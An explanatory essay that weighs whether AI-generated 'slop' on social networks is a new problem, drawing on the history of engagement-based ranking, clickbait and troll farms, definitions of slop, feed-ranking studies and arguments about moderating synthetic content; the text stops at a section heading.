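# Is AI-generated content on social networks a new problem, or the old problem of low-quality content made with another tool?

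## What exactly is in dispute?

Social networks such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube now carry large amounts of AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Much of it is poor, and people disagree about whether this is a new problem. Some argue that low-quality content filled these networks long before language models existed, and that AI is just the latest tool for making it. Others argue that AI has changed the problem, because a network works differently when such content costs almost nothing to make and nobody can tell whether a person is behind it.

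The dispute is, more or less, whether anything is wrong with an AI-generated post that is not also wrong with the same post typed by a person. For example, two posts on the same network both read: "My grandmother was a nurse for forty years and never gave us antibiotics. She put sliced onion in our socks. Share this before they delete it." A man typed one of them to collect likes. A language model wrote the other after a one-line request, and somebody pasted it in unchanged. The grandmother is invented in both. Each post reaches ten thousand people, a few of whom put off taking a sick child to the doctor.

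Both posts reach their readers through a feed, the stream of posts that appears when someone opens the app. On most large networks, software chooses the order. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a Columbia University report on a March 2026 workshop, describes such feeds as ranked by predicted relevance, likely engagement or other objectives, and not by date alone. Engagement is the measurable response to a post, such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time. It need not mean approval. Axios' *AI slop is ruining all of our favorite places to scroll* (2025) points out that people who replay a clip to check whether it is AI-generated add to the engagement the algorithm uses.

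A post is AI-generated when a model produced it and a person changed little afterwards. It is AI-assisted when a person wrote it, or substantially reworked it, with a model's help. Any count of AI posts depends on where researchers draw this line, and they draw it in different places. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of crediting and trust in social media feeds, gave its participants a much wider definition, covering any post that someone created or modified with generative AI, "entirely or in part". Partial generation includes using a model to add, replace or remove parts of existing material. This definition would therefore include a holiday photograph with a stranger erased from the background, although hardly anyone in this dispute is worried about such edits.

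### The same-harm argument

Spelled out, the case for calling AI-generated posts an old problem has five steps. Call it the same-harm argument.

1. Feeds reward response, not quality.
2. Bad posts that draw a response therefore beat good posts that do not.
3. The harm a post does comes from what is on the page and how far it travels.
4. Identical posts that travel equally far therefore do identical harm.
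5. So the tool that made a post is irrelevant, and the remedy is to change what feeds reward.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims about how ranking works. Step 3 is a philosophical claim about where harm comes from, and step 4 depends entirely on it.

People reach the conclusion for different reasons. The blogger Nielsen, in *In The Beginning There Was Slop*, recalls that many people saw early blogging as low-quality writing in unheard-of quantities. He argues that WordPress and Blogger were never to blame, and that the bad posts lacked thought, care and intention. That makes the tool irrelevant, as step 5 requires, but care and intention are facts about a writer, so Nielsen's reason is hard to reconcile with step 3. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation and spoke at the Columbia workshop, comes closer to the argument as stated. According to Weedon and colleagues, she observed that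 a synthetic image and a real photograph stripped of its context could serve the same purpose in a campaign, and that the label "made with AI" may become less and less useful for judging risk.

Those who consider the problem new have three main replies. First, a network that can absorb one bad post may not be able to absorb ten thousand. Second, readers can no longer tell whether a person wrote a post or takes responsibility for it. Third, counts of likes and replies no longer measure how many people responded once software can run the accounts.

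Someone who makes the reply about quantity can grant that the two onion posts do identical harm and still reject step 5, because step 4 compares one post with another and step 5 is a conclusion about a whole network. Participants at the Columbia workshop drew a similar line between harms that people can trace to a particular piece of content and harms that accumulate. The reply about authors, that something off the page matters to readers, is an objection to step 3. The reply about counts is an objection to the remedy. A platform that wants to reward something better than raw response will probably still measure it from what accounts do, and if many accounts are not people, the new measure has the same fault as the old one.

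DiResta holds several of these positions together. In her view, a single fake review can be irrelevant while 10,000 of them are a different problem, and most of what AI has added to manipulation is in behaviour, such as swarms of replies that imitate a consensus with little effort. So a person can accept that content matters more than its origin in any single case and still think that AI has changed the situation.

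### New in what sense, and whose words?

Part of the dispute is over what "new" means. A problem can be new in kind if social networks never had it before. It can be new in scale if they already had it but now have far more of it. Or it can be new in who can cause it, if something that used to take skill, money or staff is now open to almost anyone.

404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* describes spammers posting clips in bulk until recommendation systems pick one up, just as a brute-force attack in computer security tries possibilities until one works. Each clip may take only seconds or minutes to make. The lead example is an AI-generated video of a creature that turns into a spider and then into a nightmarish giraffe, with 362 million views. Clips made by people can also reach enormous audiences, so the view count by itself proves little, and the short production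 time matters more to the article's argument about scale.

A better example of a change in who can make such content is a December 2025 video showing a coup in France that never happened. According to Weedon and colleagues, it was made by a 17-year-old school student in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, with no apparent interest in French politics. The video passed 12 million views on Facebook. Meta refused to take it down, and President Emmanuel Macron then intervened without success. Faked news footage is old, but few school students could once have made it convincing enough to trouble a head of state.

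Ben Kusin, founder of the AI studio Kartel, told Axios that slop is not new, citing the television show "America's Funniest Home Videos", but said AI had "democratized the ability for people to make that at scale". He thus denies that slop is new in kind but concedes the other two sorts of novelty. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, doubt that these sorts can be kept separate. They call the flood of slop a difference in degree that becomes a difference in kind, and suggest that it might change how people behave collectively even if no single item manipulates anyone. If they are right, there must be some amount of slop past which readers or moderators stop coping in the ways they used to. They give a reason to look for that threshold but do not say where it is.

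Authorship also involves three separate questions: whether a person wrote the words, whether a person vouches for them and will answer for them if they turn out to be false, and who that person is. After Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, media organisations there launched a news programme with two synthetic presenters, La Chama and El Pana, who helped shield the human journalists behind the reporting from the government's crackdown. People wrote the reports and news organisations vouched for them, but the journalists' names were deliberately hidden. The typed onion post is nearly the opposite case, because a person wrote it and his name may well be on the account, but he would not defend a word of it. When a manager reads a model's draft, agrees with it and posts it under their own name, a known person vouches for words that a machine composed.

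### What counts as slop?

"Slop" is the usual word for low-quality AI-generated content, but the term is older than that use. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, found it on the anonymous message board 4chan from 2010, where users applied it to films and other culture they considered lazy and generic. People began applying it to AI-generated content after image generators appeared. Dictionaries now differ on whether the word can describe content made by people. Cambridge's 2025 entry covers very poor internet content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", so it can include human work, while Oxford's definition covers only the output of language models.

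Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, propose three properties that typical AI slop shares:

- **Superficial competence.** The thing looks as if it took skill, but it lacks substance, craft or anything that its maker wanted to communicate. Their examples are work memos with good grammar and "Shrimp Jesus", a photorealistic blend of Christ and crustacean that spread on Facebook in 2024.
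- **Asymmetric effort.** It took far less work than the same thing would have taken without AI.
- **Mass producibility.** It belongs to a system of production and distribution that can turn out more of the same for a mass audience.

They offer these as a family resemblance, meaning features that slop tends to have, and do not expect them to settle every case. Only superficial competence describes the post itself. Effort and mass production describe how it was made, so the generated onion post can be slop while the identical typed one is not. Other definitions also separate the two posts. The software developer Simon Willison defines slop as AI-generated content that nobody requested and nobody reviewed, and Pereira (2026), in *From slop to slop*, says that it is about volume and not quality. None of this refutes the same-harm argument, because a definition cannot show that one post hurts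 readers more than another. But it does mean that people who use the word are often already judging posts by something other than harm to readers.

Critics criticize the three properties in two ways. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a researcher quoted at length in Belshaw's *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, thinks they describe far too much. Phone cameras, filters, stock music and automatic captions all made competent-looking content easier to produce, and nobody calls the results slop. Channels where a mechanical voice reads Reddit stories over video game footage were mass-producing content before generative AI. These examples show that the standard for "little effort" changes over time, but the latest drop in effort could still be large, and Horta Ribeiro grants that AI has changed the incentives in ways that matter.

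Nishal and colleagues object that the definition does not fit its own main example, a child who generates a video of their father dancing in his underwear. The video has an audience of one, and the child made it to tell a specific joke. A family-resemblance definition can include a case that is missing one feature, but this video has neither the mass audience nor the lack of communicative intent, so it would qualify mainly because it took little effort to make.

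Slop does not have to be deceptive, either. Indicator, a publication that investigates online harms, argues in *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop* that most slop is not misinformation, because it typically does not present itself as genuine. The onion post is in the deceptive minority because its family memory is made up.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers can recognise slop consistently. They asked 19 people who work in writing, linguistics, language technology and related fields to define it. Several described slop written by humans: padded marketing copy, school essays that repeat the same few linking words, and answers written without thought. Three professional copy-editors then judged a mix of human and machine writing, made up of news articles and short answers to search queries. On average they called 36% of the texts slop,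 but they seldom agreed on which ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Agreement was somewhat higher, from 0.07 to 0.21, on a measure that allows for how uncommon the label was. The editors agreed much more about which passages were faulty, with overlap between pairs of 0.64 to 0.80, but not about how many faulty passages make a text slop. Shaib and colleagues conclude that people can perceive human text as slop and that not all AI-generated text reads that way. Both points were already in the editors' written guide, so the 19 experts' descriptions are better evidence that human slop exists.

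Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dated between January 2023 and October 2025. They sorted what these ordinary users said into four themes, and one comment could fall under several.

| Theme | Count | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | merged bodies, cruelty to animals, broken plots, false facts |
| Algorithmic overreach | 110 | cluttered feeds, "not interested" buttons that do nothing |
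| User resistance | 103 | blaming creators and executives, blocking, quitting |
| Entertainment | 80 | enjoyment, nostalgia for the older internet |

Most of the defects people named would also be defects in human work. Visual faults came up 108 times and moral ones 92 times, while objections to non-human origin itself came up 35 times, the fewest of the five kinds of defect. This appears to favour the same-harm argument, but the count may understate objections to origin, because everyone in the sample had already written or replied to the words "AI slop" and had little need to add that the content came from a machine.

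Some of the 35 are also hard to explain away. Reddit users liked the message of an AI-generated picture supporting transgender children but still rejected the picture, and one wanted a human artist to redraw it. Another conceded that even Elsagate, a YouTube scandal over disturbing videos aimed at children, showed more artistry and effort than AI slop did. These people objected partly to where the content came from.

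Others directed the phrase "human slop" at the people and incentives behind the content. In 68 cases, users said they enjoyed the content, sometimes with embarrassment. Li and Banks therefore define slop partly as content that its audience argues over. Their sample leans towards people who care enough to post about the subject, and a single researcher did the initial coding. They also expect some of the complaints to become outdated, since newer models produce fewer merged limbs and misspelt signs. Better images would not resolve users' objections to the content's origin or volume.

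## How did low-quality content beat better content before language models?

The first two steps of the same-harm argument are that feeds promote posts that get a response, and that bad posts therefore beat better ones. Most of the support for these steps comes from before language models could write a passable post. Complaints about low-quality writing are much older. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* traces them back through Grub Street, the part of London where poor writers produced pamphlets and sensational stories in the early 1700s. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary made the street's name a byword for "mean production". Grub Street pamphlets needed buyers, but much of the web is free to read, advertisers pay for views and clicks, and software decides which pages people come across. A publisher can therefore earn money by making pages that the software will show people, whether or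 not any reader would have paid for them.

### Content farms and Google's Panda update

The first big example comes from web search, where companies called content farms found out what people were typing into Google and paid writers to produce matching articles. The Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011) names Demand Media, which put out thousands of articles a day. Miller (2011), in *Seeking to Weed Out Drivel, Google Adjusts Search Engine*, explains that a high place in the results brought visitors, who generated advertising income or sales.

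On 24 February 2011, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a ranking change, later known as Panda, that noticeably altered the results for 11.8% of queries. It lowered pages that copied other sites or were of little use, and raised original reporting, research and analysis. Google had also just released a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked. It did not use that data to build Panda, but the change addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all English-language users and affected about another 2% of US queries. An August extension to other languages typically affected 6–9% of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

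Panda is a good precedent for changing what ranking rewards as a remedy, because Google could demote a page without knowing who had written it. However, the figures are Google's own, and they count searches whose results changed, not the readers or income the farms lost. Advertisers also kept paying for views. A site that lost its search traffic could look for readers elsewhere, and by 2014 Facebook was an obvious place to find them.

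### Clickbait on Facebook

Clickbait is a link whose headline holds back what the reader needs to know, so that people must click to find out. Publishers used it to get visitors to their sites. In *News Feed FYI*, Facebook's first announcement on the subject, El-Arini and Tang (2014) admitted that the feed showed such posts to more people and placed them higher because they drew many clicks. When Facebook surveyed users, they preferred informative headlines 80% of the time. So the company began to also rank posts by whether people stayed on the linked page or came straight back, and by whether those who clicked went on to like, comment or share.

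Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) reported in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that the change had helped, but that many Pages, the public profiles that organisations run on Facebook, still relied on clickbait. Facebook staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines and built a filter that looked for phrases typical of clickbait, like an email spam filter. Sites and Pages that kept posting clickbait would appear lower in the feed. One sample headline, similar to the onion in the socks, began "He Put Garlic In His Shoes Before Going To Bed".

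The next tactic was engagement bait, posts that goad people into responding. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) gives the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!", and the onion post's "Share this before they delete it" would also qualify. Facebook trained a model on hundreds of thousands of posts to recognise engagement bait, then demoted the posts it found and the whole Pages of repeat offenders. It exempted requests for help, such as appeals about missing children. By January 2019 it had extended the rule to 22 more languages, to comments and to the sound in videos.

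In 2014, Facebook treated likes and comments as evidence that a click had been worthwhile, but by 2017 it was penalising posts that begged for them. Publishers had either adapted to the new measure or never stopped gaming the old one. None of the three announcements gives a figure for how much bait disappeared.

### Fake news for advertising money

Before the 2016 US presidential election, operators in Macedonia and Kosovo ran websites aimed at Americans. According to Hao (2021), in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, they were funded by AdSense, Google's programme for placing advertisements on other people's sites. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation, was active in the same period, and Fortune (2017) reported that its posts reached 126 million US Facebook users. The two are best considered separately, because cutting off advertising income can ruin a business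 but would not have stopped an organisation that wanted to divide Americans.

Facebook responded to 2016 with a fact-checking programme, among other measures. The US election regulator published a letter defending Facebook (FEC, 2019). The letter quotes an academic study, which concluded cautiously that the company's efforts "may have had a meaningful impact".

The clearest count of low-quality sites overtaking better ones comes from Myanmar. In 2015, legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there. In 2016, Facebook opened Instant Articles to publishers worldwide. The programme hosted their articles inside the app and shared the advertising revenue with them. By 2017, legitimate publishers held two of the top ten places, and by 2018 they held none. A successful clickbait operator could earn thousands of dollars a month directly from Facebook,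 about ten times the average salary.

Ranking by engagement seems to have done much more damage in Myanmar after the introduction of payments let strangers with no interest in the country make a living from it. Accounts of this history usually emphasise the ranking, but Facebook's feed already favoured posts that drew clicks in 2014, and legitimate outlets still held most of the top places in Myanmar in 2015.

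The operators did not need political views either. Twinmark Media, a clickbait company in the Philippines, switched from celebrity news to promoting Rodrigo Duterte before the country's 2016 presidential election. Former employees told researchers that they had tried different material and found that pro-Duterte posts did best. Facebook removed Twinmark's pages in 2019. Hao writes that Facebook and Google had paid the company as much as $8 million by then, though neither confirmed the figure.

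### Facebook's internal report on troll farms

In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a data scientist who was about to leave Facebook, finished an internal report on troll farms, groups that post provocative material in a coordinated way. Somebody leaked it two years later. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Facebook’s fake, troll-farm Christians* (2021), a blog post, reproduces the main figures from MIT Technology Review:

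- Operators in Kosovo and Macedonia were running about 15,000 Facebook pages with mostly American audiences.
- Together the pages reached 140 million US users a month. Walmart's page, which had the second-largest US audience, reached 100 million.
- Of the users they reached, 75% had never followed any of the pages.
- Troll farms ran all 15 of the top pages aimed at Christian Americans and 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans.

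The comparison with Walmart is a little unfair because Allen treated the 15,000 pages as one. The rankings of individual pages don't have that problem. The 75% figure suggests that most of the audience came through Facebook's software, although Sydney Business Insights points out that people could also see a post because a friend had commented on or reshared it.

Most of these farms were run for money. Facebook paid some of them through Instant Articles and a similar scheme for advertisements in videos, and Allen found that at one point up to 60% of the sites enrolled in Instant Articles used the farms' writing tactics. Facebook did not penalise unoriginal posts, and a post that had already gone viral would probably do so again, so operators copied popular posts from Black Americans' pages, Reddit or Twitter into their own pages. This complicates the claim that bad posts beat good ones, because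 many of the winning posts were good posts written by other people, and the problem was who reposted them and why.

Facebook had tried to remove the farms from its payment schemes in the first half of 2019 by checking for originality and cutting off publishers who mostly copied. The checks concentrated on videos and could miss a plagiarised article. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who works on Myanmar, told Hao that operators could appeal and start earning again within hours. Five of the farm pages in Allen's report were still active in 2021.

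That year Hao and Allen also found more than 2,000 pages run from Cambodia and Vietnam that behaved like clickbait farms. Facebook called the analysis flawed and said many of the pages had never earned money on its platform. Some operators used a tool that automatically turned popular YouTube videos into articles, and Rio had seen individuals managing up to 11,000 accounts. So making junk was already partly automated before language models were in common use.

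Allen proposed that Facebook copy Google and rank pages partly by authority, meaning how much other reputable pages cite them. This would lift news organisations above farms.

### How engagement-based ranking works

Companies tune feeds to engagement because it stands for attention that they can sell to advertisers, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. The details vary, but for a single reader the process is roughly this:

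1. The software gathers posts that it could show, from accounts the reader follows and often from others.
2. It predicts how likely this reader is to respond to each post in each of several ways, such as liking it, replying or sharing.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.
5. It records what the reader does and learns from it for next time.

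Steps 2 to 4 are the core of the formula Twitter published in 2023, which Arvind Narayanan analysed for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Here is an example with invented numbers. To keep it simple, it counts responses that posts have already received instead of predicting new ones, and the rule is:

score = likes + 5 × comments

A careful post about children's fevers gets 20 likes and 2 comments, so it scores 20 + 5 × 2 = 30. A baiting post gets 15 likes and 30 comments, so it scores 15 + 5 × 30 = 165, more than five times as much despite having fewer likes.

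Facebook's real weights were further apart. According to CNN Business, an internal note for the first half of 2018 listed 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a "significant" comment, which had at least five or so different words.

| Post | Likes | Comments | Invented rule | Facebook's 2018 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 2 | 30 | 80 |
| Baiting | 15 | 30 | 165 | 915 |

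The last column assumes that every comment is long enough to count. Facebook could also adjust the total for how close the people interacting were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Neither formula accounts for who or what wrote the post or whether it is true. The baiting post would still score 165 if all thirty commenters explained that onions don't cure anything.

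Early comments also move a post up the feed, and the higher position brings more comments. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, notes the common finding that people interact more with whatever they see first. Some of the engagement a platform measures is therefore a result of its own earlier ranking decisions.

Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook made an emoji reaction worth five likes because it took the extra step of choosing an emoji as a sign of a stronger emotional impression. Posts that attracted many angry faces turned out to be more likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, and Facebook eventually cut the weight of that reaction to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Reason (2021) objected that the "love" emoji also counted for more than a like, and that people used it 11 billion times a week, compared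 with 429 million for "angry". That is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook had set out to reward anger, but a post that infuriated people still gained five times as much from each angry face as a sensible post gained from each like.

### What researchers found when they measured it

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran the most careful test in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like that. This comparison addresses a gap in earlier studies, which found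 that emotional posts spread further but didn't check whether people had simply chosen to follow emotional accounts. Attempts to repeat those studies gave mixed results.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings varied. A positive number means the algorithm's selection scored higher on that measure.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
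| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The engagement-based algorithm chose political tweets that were angrier than the newest ones and that people wanted less. Across all tweets, though, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so this study is mixed evidence for the claim that engagement-based ranking serves people badly.

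Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the same tweets, about twenty per person, by what people said they wanted, which reduced anger, partisanship and hostility. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want doesn't guarantee quality either. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study also covered only one network at one time, and it didn't check whether the tweets were true.

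Other work addresses quality more directly. Bandy and Diakopoulos, cited in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), found that Twitter's algorithmic feed carried more low-quality news than its chronological one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that randomly assigned users to a curated or chronological feed. Switching to the curated feed raised engagement, and that feed favoured political activists over traditional news outlets. The evidence here on false posts is thinner. Allen's report relied on internal analyses in which Facebook acknowledged that misinformation and clickbait tended to draw more engagement.

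### Would the faults survive without the algorithm?

If the ranking formula causes the problem, removing it should help. Larooij and Törnberg tested this on a simulated network of 500 users, each a language model playing a character based on American survey data. The users posted, reposted and followed one another for 10,000 steps. Each user's timeline held ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. In the basic version, the strangers' posts were ones that already had many reposts.

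The network soon developed familiar problems. Users mostly followed people from their own party, the most partisan users got slightly more followers and reposts, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts. Larooij and Törnberg argue that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. The basic version of the network is weak evidence for this claim because it chose strangers' posts by popularity, which is a simple recommendation algorithm.

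Their chronological version is the better test because it showed the strangers' newest posts instead. Attention was spread much more evenly. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone gets an equal share and 1 means one user or post gets everything, concentration fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. The most successful post averaged 57 reposts, down from 243. But users still followed their own side, and the link between extreme views and influence got stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background.

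They attribute what remains to a cycle in which people repost what provokes them, reposts introduce accounts to new followers, and those followers see and repost more of the same. If that is right, changing which posts the feeds reward, as the last step of the same-harm argument proposes, would remove only part of the problem. The simulation is suggestive at best, since language models may not share posts as people do. It also measured division and concentration, not quality, so it cannot show whether low-quality content would survive the change.

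### Does bad content really beat good?

"Bad" has meant several things in this evidence: angry, partisan, copied, false, from a poor source, or unwanted by the person who sees it. A post can be one of these without the others, so an angry post may still be accurate and important. Engagement is a poor measure of quality, since a comment can be thanks, a correction or an insult. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites research showing that feeds can steer people away from high-quality public affairs information and towards entertainment, but plenty of entertainment is good.

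The claim is also about averages, so no single post can prove or refute it, whether that post is a spider-giraffe or an excellent post that reaches millions. A counterexample would be a network where ranking by engagement puts better posts at the top than ranking by date would. To find one, researchers could take all the posts available to a group of users and ask people who do not know the ranking to judge their accuracy and substance. They could then compare the top of the engagement feed with the newest posts, and repeat this over several months and topics. If the engagement feed scored as well or better, the second step of the same-harm argument would fail for that network.

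Some findings already suggest this. Milli's participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings on three platforms. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election. The paper concludes that feeds can carry more "bridging" content, which appeals across political divides, and improve some social outcomes without necessarily losing engagement. But news knowledge did not improve, and users reported more bad experiences.

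The claim that low-quality content drew as much engagement as better content may be easier to defend than the claim that it drew more. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to divide coins among news sources, and they gave significantly more to high-quality ones. But they did not necessarily engage more with those sources than with poor ones. Even equal engagement would be a problem, because a feed ranked by engagement would then give good posts no advantage, and what people see would depend heavily on how much of each kind gets posted.

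## Is the harm the same whoever wrote the post?

Evidence about ranking cannot settle steps 3 and 4 of the same-harm argument, which hold that identical posts with equal reach do equal harm. The fullest academic defence of that idea comes from Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*. They ask what platforms should do about four posts:

- a false sentence about geology, copied from a language model
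- fake audio of a politician discussing electoral fraud, released just before an election
- intimate deepfakes of a famous woman (a deepfake is a realistic synthetic likeness of a real person)
- an AI-generated image from the time of the Gaza conflict, showing explosions in the shape of a Star of David destroying a city

They argue that platforms should judge all four by the rules that already apply to everyone's posts, regardless of the technology used. They reach this conclusion by rejecting two alternatives, a ban on AI-generated content and separate rules for it.

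### The case against a ban and against special rules

A ban would work only if platforms could recognise AI-generated content, and in 2024 their detection systems were weak. Some AI companies add watermarks, which are hidden signals that software can detect, but people who want to deceive can choose a tool that doesn't add them.

Fisher and colleagues put more weight on a second objection, that much AI-generated content is worth having. People use models to express themselves, others enjoy the results, and a readable summary of a policy document can help someone take part in politics. They don't think it matters that all of this was possible without AI, since people have a strong claim to use social media even though nobody strictly needs it to speak freely.

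They concede that the case against a ban could fail. If there were enough AI-generated content, and enough of it were harmful, a platform might be justified in banning all of it, including the good. They call that view premature. So even here the conclusion depends partly on quantity, and on a judgement made in 2024.

Several platforms had chosen special rules instead. Meta used to ban misleading AI-made media only if it was a video that showed people saying words they had never said. The rule would not have covered a fake video of someone silently taking a bribe. X said it would lean towards removing misleading media in borderline cases that its other rules might have allowed.

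Fisher and colleagues consider such rules arbitrary because the rules treat a post more harshly for how it was made. The rules also focused on deception, although the Star of David image can insult people who know it is fake. A platform that tried to close every gap would have to duplicate its whole rulebook for AI. It can instead apply its existing rules on dangerous falsehoods, election interference, sexual images without consent and hate speech. Fisher and colleagues rate YouTube highest in their review because it used the same threshold, a serious risk of egregious harm, for doctored videos and other misinformation.

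### The rock post, typed or pasted

Their central example is a post claiming that geologists at UC Berkeley recommend eating "at least one small rock per day". It comes from an answer that Google's AI search summaries gave in May 2024. Suppose one person makes this up and posts it, perhaps as a hoax or a joke, and another person copies the same sentence from a language model and posts that. Readers don't know which is which, so they are equally likely to take either post seriously and to hurt themselves.

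To decide what to do about either post, a moderator has to judge how dangerous it is. Meta's policy at the time was to remove falsehoods likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, fact-check less dangerous hoaxes or reduce their reach, and leave harmless jokes up. A moderator can choose among these options without knowing who wrote the post.

This seems right to me as a matter of logic, but narrower than it first looks.

 

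In both versions of the example, a person read the sentence and chose to publish it, so the example doesn't show what to do about an account that no person runs. It also assumes that both versions reach the same audience and that readers don't know the sentence's origin. Fisher and colleagues state this last assumption explicitly and later drop it.

They also believe that some of what matters is not in the post itself. They argue that on a platform committed to free speech, harm is not enough to justify removing a post, because the person who posted it must also have breached a duty. Whether someone does wrong by sharing a hateful picture, for example, depends on whether they share it to condemn it or to humiliate its targets. Step 3 of the same-harm argument is therefore stronger than the claim they defend, which is only that the choice of tool makes no moral difference.

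### What the argument concedes

Fisher and colleagues accept that readers have an interest in knowing where a statement came from. Someone reading an essay that disputes human-caused climate change would want to know whether an oil lobbyist, a climatologist or a chatbot wrote it. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly treats a human expert's authorship of a text as evidence that its view deserves attention.

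For this reason they approve of labels on AI-generated content, though they expect deceivers not to use them. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, goes further and argues that platforms should enforce a duty to label. She worries, among other things, that unlabeled machine text could weaken the general expectation that people mean what they assert, a harm that no single post causes. But she exempts text that a person pastes into a post and adopts as their own, because it becomes part of what that person is expressing. Under this exemption, the pasted rock post would need no label if the person posting it meant it.

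A label can also change how people interpret a post. Listeners may take the fake politician audio as satire if its creator labels it as AI-generated, or as a failed attempt at disinformation if the platform adds the label later. Either way, the audio misleads fewer people, and a rule about misleading content may no longer apply to it. The effect of labeling text is harder to predict, because language models are often right and a label could make some readers more trusting. For the woman in an intimate deepfake, a label does very little to reduce the harm. The moderation rule stays the same in all these cases, but a post's origin now affects how much harm it does, because readers know about it.

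Fisher and colleagues concede most about bots, which are accounts that software runs without continual human involvement. A bot has no right to free speech, so removing its post wrongs no speaker, and only the audience's interests count in favour of leaving the post up. A platform can therefore justify restricting a harmful post from a bot more easily than the same words from a person. Fisher and colleagues also think that people's interest in dealing with other people outweighs their interest in seeing what bots produce, and that a platform "swamped by bots" would undermine their interest in dealing with people. They consider it reasonable for a platform to ban bots, show their posts less, or allow those that declare themselves.

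They then defer the question because a bot's posts may not break any content rule. That is reasonable in an article about moderation, but it leaves out much of what people mean when they call AI a new problem for social networks.

### From single posts to the whole feed

Any moderation rule of this kind would allow most slop. The spider that turns into a giraffe doesn't endanger, defame or humiliate anyone, so a moderator has no reason to remove it. Whether the platform's ranking system should have shown it to 362 million people is a separate question.

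In a footnote, Fisher and colleagues conjecture that ignoring the technology used to make content has merits in ranking too. One of the article's reviewers had worried that a large amount of synthetic content could distort people's view of reality even if each item was innocuous. Fisher and colleagues agree, but reply that human content can do the same. If every video someone sees of university students shows them protesting angrily, that person will get a false idea of students, even if all the videos are authentic. Platforms plausibly have a duty to choose responsibly what they show, and that duty covers all content.

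The reply succeeds against the view that only AI-generated content can distort. But accepting it means no longer judging posts one at a time, because none of the protest videos is at fault. The harm comes from the mixture, which depends on how much of each kind of content people produce. Fisher and colleagues themselves say that generative AI "massively increases the problem" but requires the same approach. They don't show that this approach can keep up with the increase.

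Legal scholars had already criticised thinking about moderation one post at a time. Evelyn Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) calls it misleading to picture moderation as a court that repeatedly applies rules to individual posts. *Generated Intelligence* (Branda, 2025), a commentary on the article by Fisher and colleagues, turns from rules to how generated text affects people's judgement and sense of responsibility, particularly in healthcare.

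Howard has since moved in this direction. In *Remove or Reduce?*, a UCL Uncovering Politics podcast episode about a newer paper he wrote with Kira, he says that banning extreme weight-loss advice would be disproportionate, but that platforms are still responsible for the harm it can do when vulnerable people are "bombarded with streams of it". He recommends demotion, which Facebook had used against engagement bait. Platforms would leave such posts up but show them less often to everyone.

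A platform can demote diet posts without checking who wrote them, so the principle of ignoring the technology extends to ranking, though it doesn't guarantee a good feed. According to Li and Banks, Facebook's vice president of product, Jagjit Chawla, has said that the company treats slop the same as human-generated content. They object that this leaves curation to users. Facebook's feed can treat AI-generated and human posts alike and still have all the faults of engagement-based ranking.

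To show that neutrality about who wrote a post is itself the mistake, a critic would have to compare two feeds matched in accuracy, tone, variety and subject, one written by people and one by models, and find that users of the second are worse off. Nobody has run that comparison, but there is an experiment on single messages.

### Does knowing the author change the effect?

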